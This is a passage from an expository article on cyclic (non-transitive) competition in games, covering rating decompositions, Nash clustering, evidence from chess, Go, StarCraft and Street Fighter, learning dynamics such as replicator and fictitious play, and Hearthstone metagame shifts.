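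The log-odds among *n* players are a sum of at most *n*/2 discs (rounded down), and Bertrand and colleagues prove that at most one of them is transitive. This is because the coordinates of different discs are orthogonal, meaning that if you take a list of coordinates from each of two discs and multiply them player by player, the products add up to zero. A transitive disc can be rotated so that one of its lists contains only positive numbers. If two discs were transitive, the products of their positive lists would all be positive and could not add up to zero. Bertrand and colleagues classify a game as transitive if its largest disc is, so smaller discs can still create cycles among closely matched players.

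*Re-evaluating Evaluation* instead uses multidimensional Elo, which keeps each player's ordinary rating and fits discs only to the remainder. It was tested on Go programs, including two versions of AlphaGo and a program called Zen. The first version of AlphaGo beat the second in 70% of games, the second beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three matches, while multidimensional Elo predicted the right one in all three. However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that multidimensional Elo can still be manipulated by adding copies of agents.

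### Games with endless players

A neural network's weights determine how it plays, so a game such as Go has far too many possible agents to list in a table. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi and colleagues replace the table with a function φ(*v*, *w*), which gives the payoff to agent *v* against agent *w* and changes sign when the agents swap places. They call this a functional-form game and prove that every such game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. The proof assumes that the set of agents is compact (roughly, that the weights are bounded) and that each region of it has a definite probability, so that averages over all agents are defined.

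The construction follows the three-player example. Let *f*(*v*) be agent *v*'s average payoff against all agents. The transitive part of *v*'s payoff against *w* is *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*), and the cyclic part is what remains. Every agent's average payoff in the cyclic part is zero, so wins against some opponents must be balanced by losses against others.

The theorem guarantees that the split exists, but the result depends on how much weight each kind of agent gets in the average and on the scale used for payoffs. For example, suppose an Elo game has log-odds of 2 for A against B, 2 for B against C and 4 for A against C. The cyclic part is zero when payoffs are measured in log-odds, but it makes up 5% of the sum of squared payoffs when they are measured by how far each win rate is above 50%. A finite sample of agents also cannot show that a game has no cycles. For example, someone who had seen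 only rock and paper would conclude that paper was better.

### Nash clustering

Czarnecki and colleagues measure cycles without using ratings. Their method, Nash clustering, finds a Nash equilibrium of the whole game and puts every strategy the equilibrium uses into the first cluster. It then removes those strategies, finds an equilibrium among the rest to form the second cluster, and repeats until none are left. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly, which is always unique.

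A cluster's position indicates strength, and its size indicates how much non-transitivity there is at that level. Strictly ordered strategies each form their own cluster, while rock, paper and scissors form a single cluster of three. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that each cluster, played as a suitable mixture, at least breaks even against any later one, though individual members may still lose. For example, suppose a fourth strategy is added to rock, paper and scissors that beats rock and loses to the other two. Playing the original three equally often beats the fourth on average, so it falls into the second cluster, even though it forms a cycle with rock and scissors.

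A cluster can also be large for reasons other than cycles. Two strategies that always draw with each other and beat everything else share a cluster, and so do exact copies of one strategy. Czarnecki and colleagues remove duplicates before clustering. They don't claim their method is the only or best way to separate strength from cycling.

### Choosing a measure

An older measure, from the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith, counts the trios in which each player beats one of the others. As *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) explains, if every pair has a winner and there are no such trios, the whole set can be ranked consistently. The table gives three of the measures for five games.

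| Log-odds: A against B, B against C, A against C | Cyclic share | Cyclic trios | Nash cluster sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2, 2, 4** | 0% | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| **3, 2, 1** | 38% | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| **3, 0.1, 0.1** | 33% | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| **3, 0.1, −0.1** | 38% | 1 | 3 |
| **1, 1, −1** | 100% | 1 | 3 |

Between the third and fourth games, A's win rate against C drops from 52.5% to 47.5%. The cyclic share barely changes, but the number of cyclic trios rises from zero to one and the three clusters merge. This is because the cyclic share depends on margins of victory, while the other two measures can change abruptly when the favorite in a close match changes.

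The cyclic share is the most useful of these for predicting results, because it measures how much a single rating per player would miss. The disc decomposition can then be used to tell whether the misfit comes from cycles or from uneven consistency. Counting cyclic trios is a better way to learn whether any ranking agrees with every head-to-head result. Patrick Slater's related measure is the smallest number of results that must be reversed to obtain a ranking, but Strang and colleagues note that finding it is impractical for large groups.

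Nash clustering is better than the cyclic share for finding out whether the strongest strategies counter one another. If rock-paper-scissors gained 100 much weaker players that all lost heavily to the original three and differed among themselves only in strength, ratings would explain nearly all the results, so the cyclic share would fall almost to zero. The top cluster would still contain rock, paper and scissors, and a player who wanted to win would still have to choose among them.

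## How cyclic are the games people actually play?

Czarnecki and colleagues propose that the games people play for enjoyment are shaped like a spinning top, where height is the strength of a strategy and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of about that strength. A few strategies at the bottom lose to nearly everything, and a few at the top beat nearly everything. In the wide middle, many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles.

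Czarnecki and colleagues argue that to keep playing, people need to feel that practice helps, so stronger strategies must mostly beat weaker ones. Rock-paper-scissors offers no such progress, and people hardly ever use it to measure skill. Players also like variety, so a good game has several styles that do equally well overall, such as chess openings that work against some replies and fail against others. Czarnecki's group expects this variety to shrink as players improve, until results at the highest level depend mostly on skill.

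### Strategies that agree on who wins

They prove one part of this picture, that long cycles exist. Suppose each player can send the other *n* bits of information (*n* yes-or-no answers) through their moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. Then, for any pattern of wins and losses we choose, the game contains 2ⁿ strategies that beat one another in that pattern.

To build them, one numbers the strategies and writes a table of who should beat whom. Each strategy uses its early moves to spell out its own number in binary, and reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves. Both strategies look up the pair in the table and play a prearranged sequence of moves that gives the listed result. The table gives a cycle if each strategy beats every lower-numbered one, except that the last loses to the first. The first then beats the last, which beats the one before it, and so on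 down to the second, which beats the first.

In Go, players can signal their strategies to each other by the order in which they place their stones. The board has 361 points, so if the centre stays empty, each player can fill 180. Neither side captures anything while doing this, and there are more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible orders. After 360 moves the board looks the same whatever the order was. Black then either resigns or plays in the centre and wins, according to a table that sets which strategy beats which. The table can contain any pattern of wins, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits of signalling, enough for any pattern among 47 strategies, while rock-paper-scissors allows none because the first move ends the game. For ten minutes of a video game such as StarCraft, Czarnecki and colleagues count 36,000 bits, sent by characters who meet and make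 60 tiny movements a second.

We can learn little about serious play from these strategies, because the loser in each pair deliberately resigns based on the order in which the opponent placed some stones. Czarnecki and colleagues agree that people are unlikely to play this way, and that the proof does not establish the spinning top. Since the table can contain any pattern, the same construction can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ Go strategies that form a perfect ranking. The theorem therefore does not show how common cycles are.

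They also repeated the calculation for tic-tac-toe while allowing only strategies that search a fixed number of moves ahead. The guaranteed cycle length dropped quickly as the search got deeper, which fits the narrowing top. But the theorem gives only a minimum length, so a smaller minimum does not prove that the cycles themselves are shorter.

### Nine games and their sampled agents

Even tic-tac-toe has about 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently, too many to list, so Czarnecki and colleagues tested their hypothesis on samples. For eight small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, they set up 2,000 agents from standard search programs. The agents differed in how far they searched and in the random seed that fixed their choices when the search found no answer. Removing agents with identical results left about 1,000 per game. For the ninth game,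 StarCraft II, they took 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program.

They then sorted each game's agents into Nash clusters. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the weakest and strongest agents. The pattern was different in some games that theorists invented. In Blotto, each player divides 10 units among 5 fields and tries to have more units than the opponent on as many fields as possible. The clusters kept growing with strength, because the fields are interchangeable and a strong player has to randomise over all the rearrangements of a good division. Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, gave similar results.

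The shape depends partly on how the agents were chosen. Of the 2,000 search agents, 900 were trying to lose, and Czarnecki and colleagues included them to make sure they found the lower tip. The method also gives weak agents more variety than strong ones. Fifty tic-tac-toe agents that don't search at all make fifty different sets of random moves. If the fifty agents search all nine moves instead, they solve the game, so their random seeds make no difference and only one agent remains after duplicates are removed.

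The StarCraft sample has a different bias. AlphaStar's developers trained new agents to beat earlier ones, but the earliest agents never learned to defend against later ones, so they sit at the bottom of the spinning top, where agents trying to lose would be. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that this result describes AlphaStar's agents more than StarCraft, and expect a fairer sample to show only the upper half of the spinning top.

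An appendix to the paper gives a more general reason for caution. It describes a game with 1,000 imaginary strategies, each with a strength drawn at random from a bell curve. The payoff between two strategies is the difference in their strengths plus a random number. Nothing in this game corresponds to a style of play, yet it too has the shape of a spinning top. Strategies can share a cluster only if their strengths are close relative to the size of the random part, and a bell curve puts most strategies close together in the middle.

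Czarnecki and colleagues present this as a possible model of real games, but it also shows that the shape is easy to produce. A wide middle may mean only that most of the sampled strategies were average. Random error in the results can have the same effect as the random part of the payoffs, so a game whose strategies can be perfectly ranked can look like a spinning top if each pair of strategies plays too few matches.

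They did find the shape without sampling in one invented game. Players take turns to flip a bit that both can see, leave it alone, or end the game by naming its value. With three turns each, there are only 161 strategies. The clusters are widest in the middle, where they reach 40 strategies. Sampling therefore cannot be the only source of the shape, although this is not a game people actually play.

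### Chess and xiangqi between humans

Programs set to play badly don't play like weak humans, so results from search agents may not carry over to people. For this reason, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) studied human games in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*. They collected more than a billion records from two online servers, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games a month, or about 1.4 million a year.

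They treated each band of ratings as one strategy and averaged the results between each pair of bands across both colours. Where a pair had played no games, they filled in the score the Elo formula predicts. They then measured Nash clusters and counted cycles of three bands. Both measures peaked between ratings of 1300 and 1700, in every year from 2013 to 2020 and on the second server in 2019.

Most players' ratings also fall in this range. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players get stuck there because they face so many counter-strategies, and they recommend learning a wider range of openings. Their evidence that players get stuck consists of threads on chess forums.

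Rating bands are a poor stand-in for styles of play, because players rated around 1500 include both cautious and reckless ones, and averaging over them hides any cycle among their styles. A cycle among bands would mean, for example, that players rated 1520 outscore those rated 1510, who outscore those rated 1500, who outscore those rated 1520. Ratings rise when people win, so it is hard to see why large groups of lower-rated players would consistently outscore higher-rated ones.

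Chance could easily produce such cycles. Sanjaya and colleagues counted any average score above zero as a win, however small. Their largest clusters contain around 50 bands, so each band must be narrow. Suppose three bands are spaced 10 points apart, Elo's predictions are exactly right, and there are no draws. The recorded results would then form a cycle about 16% of the time with 100 games between each pair, and about 5% of the time with 1,000 games.

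Filling empty cells from the Elo formula has the opposite effect, because a formula based on one rating per player never produces a cycle. Empty cells are most common at very high and very low ratings, where there are few games. False cycles would therefore tend to appear in the crowded middle and disappear at the ends, the pattern Sanjaya and colleagues found. The same bias would appear every year and on both servers, so the agreement between data sets does not rule it out.

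They report no estimate of how many cycles chance would produce. One could estimate this by simulating results from the ratings alone, with the same number of games in each cell, and counting the cycles. One could also split the real games in half and check whether the same bands form cycles in both halves. Without such a test, the measured cycling in human chess could be mostly noise.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to xiangqi, or Chinese chess, in *JiangJun* and also found the most cycling in the middle. They had just over 10,000 human games, so even with only 50 bands, each of the 1,225 pairs of bands would have about eight games. Over eight games, players rated 100 points lower than their opponents come out ahead about 12% of the time.

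Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three versions of a xiangqi program that had trained against itself. The first beat the second in 62% of games, and the second beat the third in 54%. The third apparently beat the first in 63%, although the paper misprints which two versions played that match. Each pair played at least 100 games. If two players were equal, a given one would score 54 or more out of 100 about a quarter of the time, so the second version's win over the third may be luck.

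### Named players and game characters

Bertrand and colleagues looked at individual players, using 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200, and 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games. They kept only pairs of players who had met often, and fitted a single disc, which can represent either a ranking or a cycle. For chess players who had met more than 80 times, the disc was a pure ranking. StarCraft looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

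They also analysed the agents from the nine-game test. In the games usually thought to be transitive, including Go and AlphaStar's StarCraft, the main disc gave a ranking. When they hid a fifth of the results and predicted them, discs usually did better than Elo, with the largest gains in Blotto and Kuhn poker. They conclude that real games are mostly transitive but not additive, meaning that players can be ranked, but the log-odds of A beating C are not the sum of the log-odds of A beating B and B beating C.

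This method may understate cycling because it leaves out any cycles in the smaller discs. Requiring many meetings reduces noise but also leaves fewer loops of matches in which a cycle could appear, so part of the transitivity at high thresholds could come from missing matches.

Counts of local cycles seem to show the opposite. In *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2017) looked for three-way cycles in seven sets of comparisons. They report that 23.86% of possible loops were cycles among the 35 characters of the fighting game Street Fighter IV, and that 34 of the characters belonged to at least one. For the team game Dota, they report 97.58%, with 550 of 757 players in at least one cycle.

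The percentages can't fit the definition Duan and colleagues give, which is the share of all possible loops, counting both directions round each trio. Among 35 characters, no set of results without ties can make more than 14% of those loops cyclic. The problem is worse for the Dota data, where 10,442 records cover at most 4% of the 286,146 possible pairs, so nearly every trio must have missing matches.

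The paper also doesn't report how many cycles would be expected by chance. If all the Street Fighter characters were equally good and a coin flip decided each pairing, a quarter of all trios would form cycles, and almost every character would be in one. The data contain only about eight matches per pair of characters, so evenly matched characters would often look as if one beat the other.

Duan and colleagues' predictions suggest that little of this cycling is useful for predicting winners. On unseen Street Fighter matches, a model with one rating per character picked the winner 53.3% of the time, compared with 53.6% for their model, which allows cycles. The difference is smaller than the variation between test runs. They could not make meaningful predictions for Dota because the matches were too sparse. The Street Fighter result fits Tang and colleagues' finding that one main rating per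 player usually predicts best.

Hamilton and colleagues proposed a statistic in 2024 for measuring how much cycling a game contains, but they tried it only on simulated results.

### Play at the highest level

Chess and Go involve no luck or hidden information, so each has a perfect strategy that doesn't need to randomise. A perfect player who plays one game from each side at least breaks even over the two games against any opponent, so perfect play is never part of a cycle.

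This argument fails for games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, such as poker, Blotto and StarCraft. The best way to play these games may be to mix strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the strongest pure strategies may beat one another in cycles. In Blotto, cycling does not decrease as skill increases.

However, nobody plays perfect chess or full-size Go, and there is less evidence about excellent but imperfect play. Results among elite chess players who meet often are consistent with a ranking. In the sample of 3×3 Go agents, several strategies shared the top cluster, which Czarnecki and colleagues attribute to the symmetry of the board. Strategies that draw with each other can also share a cluster.

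All these data come from players and agents that were trying to do well (or badly) in general, and the human data include no opponent built to beat one particular strong player. Cycles can be rare among typical opponents and still be easy to find by searching. In full-size Go, researchers searched for and found an attacker that beats programs stronger than any human, though amateurs can beat it. Those programs also beat the amateurs, so the three form a cycle.

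## When do learning and selection settle, and when do they go round in circles?

A game can contain a cycle of strategies without players ever cycling through them. Whether they do, and where they end up, depends on how they change strategy and on the payoffs for winning and losing. Rock-paper-scissors illustrates most of the possibilities.

### Selection in a population

Picture a large population in which each member always plays one strategy and leaves offspring in proportion to how well it does. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of the population playing strategy *i*, *f*ᵢ that strategy's average payoff against the population, and *f̄* the average payoff of everyone. The replicator equation sets the rate at which the share changes to

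*x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*).

In the replicator dynamic, strategies that do better than average spread, and those that do worse become less common. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, describe it as the most widely studied model of natural selection in population biology and evolutionary game theory.

Suppose half the population plays rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors. The average payoff is always zero when one player's gain is another's loss, so each strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff.

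| | Share | Payoff | Share after 0.1 units of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| **Paper** | 25% | 0.25 | 25.6% |
| **Scissors** | 25% | −0.25 | 24.4% |

Rock holds its share only for a moment. Once paper outnumbers scissors, rock starts to lose more often than it wins.

The product of the three shares never changes, because its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates, (*s* − *p*) + (*r* − *s*) + (*p* − *r*) = 0. It therefore stays at 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1/32. The population can never reach the equal mixture, where the product would be 1/27, or lose a strategy, which would make the product zero. It follows a closed loop on which rock, paper and scissors each peak at 50% in turn and later fall to about 19%.

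This balance is delicate. Let a win pay *w* and a loss cost *l*. The product then grows at the rate

(*w* − *l*)(1 − 3(*rp* + *ps* + *sr*)).

The second bracket is positive unless all three shares are equal, so the sign depends only on *w* − *l*. If a win gains more than a loss takes away, the product rises towards 1/27 and the population spirals in to the equal mixture. If a win gains less, the product falls towards zero and the population spirals out, spending longer and longer as nearly all rock, then nearly all paper, then nearly all scissors. In a finite population one strategy eventually dies out. If rock dies out first, scissors takes over because nothing is left to beat it.

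Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock in all three cases, so we can't tell whether a population will settle just from who beats whom. The size of each change matters too. The table's step of 0.1 lowers the product from 0.03125 to 0.03123. The product falls in the same way in any population that changes in jumps, so the population drifts outwards even with equal stakes.

### The average and the latest strategy

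Over one lap of the closed loop, paper's share ends where it began, so its average growth rate is zero. That rate is rock's share minus scissors' share, so rock and scissors have the same average share. The same argument for another strategy shows that all three average exactly one third. These averages are the Nash equilibrium shares, although the population never reaches the equilibrium.

Knowing only the long-run average would not help an opponent, but knowing the current shares always would, because the exploitability of the population's current mixture ranges from about 0.13 to 0.27 a round over the loop.

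The same gap appears in fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951 to compute equilibria. In each round, both players choose a best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these frequencies approach the set of Nash equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game.

Suppose two players both start with rock and keep their current move when two moves look equally good. They will always make the same moves as each other. They play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on, adding three rounds each time. The runs get longer because more history has built up against the next move. The frequencies still even out, because each run is a shrinking fraction of the total. After 50 runs, or 3,676 rounds, each player has played 33.3% rock, 34.7% paper and 32.0% scissors, a mixture with an exploitability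 of only 0.014. But each player has just made the same move 147 times in a row, and anyone who noticed could have won nearly all of those rounds.

Even the average can take a very long time to settle. In this example, halving its exploitability takes about four times as many rounds, which matches the rate Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 for all zero-sum games. Earlier counterexamples to his conjecture needed players to break ties in an especially unhelpful way. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) describes a game with ten moves per player in which no ties occur after the first round and halving the exploitability takes about eight times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this factor can be arbitrarily large, depending on the game. The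 construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly adds moves that make players retrace long stretches of their earlier play. In one of the resulting games, with 76 moves per player, the factor is about 256.

When a game has many equilibria, a player's average play may never settle on any one of them. In *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, Moon (2026) gives an example in which a player has two actions and can play the first with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 in equilibrium. Robinson's theorem guarantees that the player's average approaches this range. Moon proves that in a class of games like this one, where every equilibrium strategy uses all the player's actions, the average never settles on a single point if the player starts without prior beliefs, however the player breaks ties.

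### Learners without regret

Fictitious play is crude because it jumps from one pure move to another. Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied a smoother family of methods called regularised learning. The learner keeps a running total of what each strategy would have earned, and plays the mixture that maximises the total minus a penalty for concentrating on a few strategies. With the commonly used entropy penalty, each player's probabilities follow the replicator equation.

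Regularised learning methods perform very well by the usual standard, regret, which is how much more a player would have earned per round by using the best single strategy throughout. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that a regularised learner's regret falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the time elapsed, whatever the opponent does. Yet when two such learners play each other in a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every strategy, they don't settle. Almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

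The proof has two parts. First, the motion preserves volume when we plot the differences between the running totals, because each player's payoffs depend on the opponent's mixture but not on the player's own. A cloud of starting points can therefore stretch and bend but can't shrink to a point. Second, a quantity stays constant along each path, which keeps the differences within bounds. For two replicator learners in rock-paper-scissors, this quantity amounts to the product of all six probabilities. Given these two facts, a theorem that Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 implies that almost every path keeps returning close to where it started.

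The result holds for any penalty that meets mild conditions, even if the players use different penalties. If no equilibrium uses every strategy, the strategies that no equilibrium uses die out and the players cycle among the rest. The players are certain to settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) reports more generally that time averages of no-regret learning reach equilibrium in two-player constant-sum games, but that mixed equilibria do not attract the most basic evolutionary dynamics.

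The theorem assumes that the players learn in continuous time and know their exact payoffs. Learning in discrete steps doesn't make them converge either, since the steps push replicator learners outwards. The theorem shows that two players can both learn well, by a demanding standard, without either settling on a fixed strategy.

### Can any rule always reach equilibrium?

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no rule works in every game, for a particular meaning of "rule" and "works". A rule takes the players' current mixtures and gives their next ones, continuously and without randomness, and it never moves players who are already at an equilibrium. It works if some continuous measure of progress falls along every path until the players reach equilibrium, and has the same value at all equilibria connected to one another.

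The counterexample is a game with three strategies per player, whose equilibria form a closed loop. If a learning rule always settled at an equilibrium, every starting point would flow into a thin ring around that loop. Conley index theory, a branch of topology, shows that no such flow can reduce the solid set of all possible strategy mixtures to a ring, which has a hole, so some starting points must go somewhere else.

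The theorem does not cover random rules, and trivial ones, such as jumping to a random mixture, eventually come close to an equilibrium. It also requires a degenerate game, meaning one whose payoffs contain a coincidence that would almost never arise if they were chosen at random. In any other game, the players can pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it, but this hardly counts as learning because they must first solve the game.

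Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that convergent rules exist even in degenerate games if we drop the requirement that connected equilibria share one value. They conjecture that the real obstacle is computational, and that if a rule reached equilibrium in every game and each of its steps were quick to compute, finding equilibria would itself be easy, which most computer scientists doubt. They have shown that quick steps would have similarly unlikely consequences for two kinds of rule, one of which heads straight for a chosen equilibrium. For other rules, they have shown that if both the steps and the measure of progress were quick to compute, two classes of problem that computer scientists generally believe to be different would be the same. The general conjecture remains open.

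*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), which contains an earlier version of the theorem, also covers players who aim only for near-equilibria, where nobody could gain more than a small amount by switching. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the difficulty persists for amounts up to about 0.09. The near-equilibrium result requires the rule to stay still at every near-equilibrium, a much stronger demand than staying still at exact ones.

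An older result by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell may matter more for real adversaries, who rarely know what their rivals want. It concerns uncoupled rules, in which players know only their own payoffs. In some games with only one equilibrium, no uncoupled rule that meets the result's conditions reaches that equilibrium.

Learning can still converge in particular kinds of game. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) studies players who best respond to current play but sometimes stay put. It proves that, among games with a pure equilibrium, the fraction in which these players fail to settle on one shrinks to zero as the number of actions grows. Rock-paper-scissors has no pure equilibrium, so this result does not apply to it. But it is a two-player zero-sum game, and the equilibria of such a game can't form a loop like the one in the impossibility theorem,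 because any mixture of two equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium strategy.

### Methods that do settle in zero-sum games

Suppose one player chooses a number *x* and wants the product *xy* to be small, while the other chooses *y* and wants it to be large. The equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0. In each round, both players simultaneously move their numbers in the direction that helps them, by a tenth of the other's number. They circle the equilibrium, getting about 0.5% farther away each round. After 1,000 rounds they are about 145 times as far away as when they started.

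Suppose each player instead first predicts where that step would take both of them, then moves from the original position using the payoffs at the predicted one. Each step brings them about 0.5% closer to equilibrium, and after 1,000 steps less than 1% of the original distance remains. The first method goes wrong because each player reacts to a position that the other is already leaving.

This look-ahead procedure is called the extra-gradient method. Optimistic methods get a similar effect with less computation by using the last two rounds to estimate the next one. The 2022 paper by Milionis and colleagues lists both among the methods proven to make the players' latest strategies, not just their averages, converge in zero-sum games.

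*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) instead changes the rewards, adding a term that depends on the player's own strategy. This steadily reduces a quantity similar to the one that stayed constant for regularised learners. In rock-paper-scissors, penalising players more for the moves they use most has the same effect as making wins worth more than losses, and turns the closed loop into an inward spiral. In most other games the penalty also moves the resting point away from the true equilibrium, so it has to be reduced or corrected as learning goes on.

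A proof of convergence doesn't establish how long convergence will take. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025), an optimistic method finished very close to equilibrium in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, while a plain evolutionary method ended about 12% farther away than it began, on a standard measure of the difference between mixtures. With 100 strategies the optimistic method made no progress, and with 1,000 it made almost none. The paper's own method, which scores each candidate partly against a fixed reference opponent, closed about 60% of the distance to equilibrium with 100 strategies but only 4% with 1,000. Shi, Xie and Li were comparing their own method with rivals, so the optimistic method might have done better with other settings.

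### Why similar competitors form a ranking

So far the strategies have been given in advance. If selection makes players more alike, the cycles among them can disappear even though the game is unchanged.

Suppose three players draw their moves from the same mixture of 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, except that with probability *d* each plays a favourite move instead, which is rock for one, paper for another and scissors for the third. A player's expected payoff in a match is *d*(1 − *d*) times the difference between the two favourites' payoffs against the shared mixture, plus *d*² times the payoff when the favourites meet directly. When *d* is small, the result depends mostly on how well each favourite does against the shared mixture, which ranks them paper, rock, scissors from best to worst. The cyclic share in the table comes from the Helmholtz-Hodge decomposition, applied to payoffs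 instead of log-odds.

| Probability of the favourite move | Scissors player's payoff against paper player | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 1 | 100% |
| **50%** | 0.125 | 89% |
| **25%** | −0.031 | 47% |
| **10%** | −0.035 | 9% |
| **5%** | −0.021 | 2% |

The cycle breaks when *d* falls below one third, because the paper player then beats the scissors player. Reducing *d* from 10% to 5% cuts the squared cyclic part to a sixteenth of its size, but the squared ranked part only to a little over a quarter.

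Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, prove that this is a general pattern. They assume that performance varies smoothly with the players' traits. Near any point where performance has a slope, so that a small change in some trait gives an advantage, the squared ranked part shrinks with the square of the population's spread, and the squared cyclic part shrinks with the fourth power or faster. As the spread goes to zero, the probability that the players form a ranking with no cycles goes to 1. This fits an earlier result by Strang and colleagues that competition is more transitive when a player's performance against one opponent better predicts its performance against another.

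The slope is essential, because if the three players' shared mixture is the equal one, each favourite has a payoff of zero against it and only the *d*² part remains. The paper player then beats the rock player, who beats the scissors player, who beats the paper player, however small *d* is. The slope also vanishes at an equilibrium inside the range of possible traits. Both parts then shrink with the fourth power, so making players more alike no longer removes the cycles. These cycles persist only if at least two traits affect each other's value. With only one trait, the ranked part still dominates.

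Cebra and Strang also simulated populations that reproduced with small random changes. In a prisoner's dilemma, where selection pushed everyone towards one extreme, the cyclic part quickly fell to zero. It fell to about 1% in a stag hunt, a game about cooperating for a larger prize, and to about 10% in chicken. When they made the random changes in chicken ten times larger, the cyclic part stayed around 40%. Even in random four-trait games that began purely cyclic, it fell to 6% by the end. These results support the theory, but they come from invented games with smooth payoffs.

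A clear ranking also doesn't mean that the population has settled. Around the 50/25/25 mixture of rock, paper and scissors, selection favours players who use more paper, so the population shifts that way. Later it favours more scissors, and then more rock. A tightly clustered population can cycle like this indefinitely, with a clear ranking at every moment, because the order changes as the population moves. The ranking lasts only where something, such as a trait reaching its limit, stops the population from moving further in the direction selection favours.

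The game still contains cycles. Cebra and Strang say that their result does not explain rankings among diverse players, or in games where a tiny change in traits can transform the outcome. They also mention the Go attacker that amateurs can beat. A group of similar players may therefore look perfectly ranked until it meets a very different opponent.

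## Do human players cycle through counter-strategies?

In laboratory games of rock-paper-scissors, groups of people drift from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, though the cycle is slow and easy to miss. Professional tennis players come much closer to a steady mix of strategies. Players of commercial games do switch to counter-strategies, but publishers change the rules so often that a cycle is hard to tell from a reaction to new rules.

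### How a metagame shifts

A metagame is the mix of strategies that a community of players uses at a given time. In the online card game Hearthstone, each player builds a deck of about thirty cards before a match, and most people play one of a few dozen well-known deck types. *Evolving the Hearthstone Meta* (2019) defines a deck's win rate against the metagame as its average win rate against all decks, weighted by how common each one is. This win rate can therefore rise or fall as other decks become more or less common, even if the deck's cards and its results against each opponent stay the same.

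Suppose slow decks beat fast decks, fast decks beat combination decks (which rely on playing certain cards together), and combination decks beat slow decks, each in 60% of games. Decks of the same type are evenly matched.

| Share of fast, slow and combination decks | Fast deck's win rate | Slow deck's win rate | Combination deck's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60%, 20%, 20%** | 50% | 54% | 46% |
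| **20%, 60%, 20%** | 46% | 50% | 54% |
| **20%, 20%, 60%** | 54% | 46% | 50% |

When fast decks are common, players have a reason to switch to slow ones. When slow decks are common, combination decks do best, and when combination decks are common, fast decks do best. *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* (2024) describes this process as a way for a metagame to balance itself. It also warns that one strategy may be better than all the others, or the metagame may stagnate.

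Players complete a cycle when they return to an old strategy because its counter has become rare. But they may also abandon a strategy for good because they have discovered a better one or because the publisher has changed the rules. If the rules have stayed the same, one way to tell a cycle from a discovery is to enter the old strategy in the current metagame. It will do well whenever its counter is rare if play is cycling, but will keep losing if players have discovered a better strategy.

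### Three years of Hearthstone

*Information theory and player archetype choice in Hearthstone* (Zuparic, Khuu and Zach, 2020) covers the game from December 2016 to December 2019, using data from the website Vicious Syndicate. Each week, 2,000 to 5,000 players sent the site records of their games. The site measured the popularity of decks only from those used by these players' opponents, because the contributors' own choices might not have been typical.

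In April 2017 the publisher released 135 new cards and barred 208 old ones from the standard format. The Malygos Druid deck, which had relied on two of the barred cards, disappeared, and players took up a new deck, Token Druid. Token Druid did well against Crystal Rogue, a deck that was one of the worst opponents for Jade Druid. In July the publisher weakened a single card and Crystal Rogue fell out of use. Token Druid, now without an easy opponent, eventually disappeared too. Jade Druid no longer faced one of its worst opponents and became more firmly established.

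Players were responding to match-ups, as the theory of counter-strategies predicts, but a rule change had started the process and the earlier decks did not return. The closest case was Ramp Druid. Players tried it in April 2017 and soon lost interest, but they were using it in September, when another rule change led them to abandon it. Even if they had dropped it completely in between, its return would not be evidence of a cycle, because the publisher had released a new set of cards in August.

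After most rule changes, the variety of decks rose sharply as players experimented and then fell as they settled on a few. Zuparic and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which is higher when play is spread more evenly over more decks. Entropy can't detect a cycle, because it depends on the shares and not on which deck has which share. In the table above, it is the same in all three rows.

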